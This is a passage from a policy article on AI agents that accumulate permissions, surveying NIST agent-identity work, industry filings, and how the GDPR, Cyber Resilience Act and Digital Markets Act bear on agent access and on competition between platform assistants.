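The agencies also recognise that risks often come from the way components interact, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with a harm they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause it. For the household with the smart lock, they would start with "the door opens while nobody is home" and trace it back through the assistant to the calendar and the inbox. They don't have to examine every possible route, but someone has to think of the harm first.

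The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies. They give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, but leave each organisation to decide who is responsible for the sum of an agent's permissions. Their guidance is general and creates no legal duty.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project. It asks how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of the data an agent has combined when the agent gains new tools, and how to decide whether the user may see the combined answer. It also asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

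*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses but still calls the project "planned". The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide for companies, with worked examples. It will begin with agents inside enterprises and leave personal agents for possible later work, so households can expect little from it soon.

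In the meantime, NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, warns against sharing passwords with agents, giving them long-lived keys and relying too heavily on human approval. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it. It acknowledges that companies have little or no control over the identity of consumer agents and may mistake them for their users. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

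Companies that responded to another NIST request, about agent security, broadly favour separate identities too. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a large group, including Okta and Cloudflare, that wants agents to have their own credentials, limited permissions and access that can be revoked very quickly. Some of these companies sell systems that would provide these controls. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

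Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility after a failure. But good records help mainly after the harm, and even a clearly identified agent can hold a dangerous combination of permissions.

OWASP's lists are advisory as well. It publishes a general list of risks and one for agents, which includes identity and privilege abuse. A customer can make any of this advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, which is roughly what Opet's letter encourages.

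### What European law requires

Three EU laws bear on accumulated access, although none of them sets a limit on an agent's total permissions.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data | In application since May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
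| Digital Markets Act | Large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" | Duties on the first gatekeepers since March 2024 |

Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. When the meeting-notes assistant described earlier starts drafting performance reviews, its OAuth scopes stay the same but its purpose changes. The employer then has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what the people concerned would expect and how the new use could affect them.

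An employer might try to avoid the problem by naming a broad purpose, such as "helping staff with their work". European data protection regulators warned in a 2013 opinion that vague purposes, such as "improving users' experience", are usually not specific enough. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR kept the principle of purpose limitation.

Of the GDPR's provisions, Article 35 comes closest to requiring a review of an agent's total permissions. An organisation must assess in advance any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people, and review the assessment when the risk changes. Regulators' guidelines from 2017 list combining datasets as a sign of high risk. An employer that adds payroll records to an assistant already connected to email may therefore have to reassess both together. The duty concerns risks to people whose data the organisation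 uses, so it wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a database of computer settings.

The law also divides responsibility. In a 2019 case about the clothing retailer Fashion ID, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. If courts treat connectors the same way, a developer could be responsible for handing data to an assistant but not for how the assistant combines it. People who use data for purely personal or household activities are exempt from the GDPR, although the companies that supply their assistants may not be.

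The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products such as smart locks and the software that supports them. Manufacturers already have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Their main duties will include assessing the risks of each product, shipping it with secure default settings and protecting it from unauthorised access. These duties should make it harder to sell a hub that lets a removed guest keep control. But a manufacturer assesses its own product, including uses it can reasonably foresee, and nobody has to assess the combination of products in a particular home. Products already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

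Article 5 of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data from their main services with data from other services unless the user consents. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year, which is a rare legal limit on repeated prompts. But Article 6 requires gatekeepers to give rival companies access, free of charge, to the operating system and virtual assistant features that their own services use. A rival assistant could therefore gain functions on a phone that only the platform's assistant had before.

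In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the same Android features as its own services, such as Gemini. It planned to finish within six months. The duty under Article 6 applies regardless of the details the proceedings specify. Gatekeepers may take security measures, but these must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

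### Platforms, employers or users

Stricter platform defaults would protect the most people, including households with no administrator, without giving users more prompts to read. But a platform can cite security to keep out competitors. In December 2024 Apple complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access under the Digital Markets Act, and that granting them all could let Meta's apps read a user's messages and emails. Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse not to open its products. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, and both could have been partly right.

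Employers can judge a combination of permissions better than platforms can, because they know what their staff do and which information is confidential. Central control is therefore the strongest option for work accounts, provided approval is quick. Okta's experience suggests that most refused requests will come from employees trying to do their jobs, so slow reviews would encourage employees to use shadow agents.

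One reason to let users choose which assistants to connect is competition. Someone who can connect only the assistant made by their phone's manufacturer has little protection if it becomes worse or more intrusive. A parent or carer may also value a capable assistant more than a company's security team would. But being free to connect an assistant doesn't mean a user understands the risks. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and the danger of a combination of permissions is much harder to see.

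Platforms can tighten their defaults without giving up competition if they apply the same limits to their own assistants. The Digital Markets Act requires equal access to features, but that access need not be broad. If Google made Gemini request each sensitive function separately, it would have a much stronger case for requiring the same of a rival. Users could still choose their assistant, but each one would start with less access.
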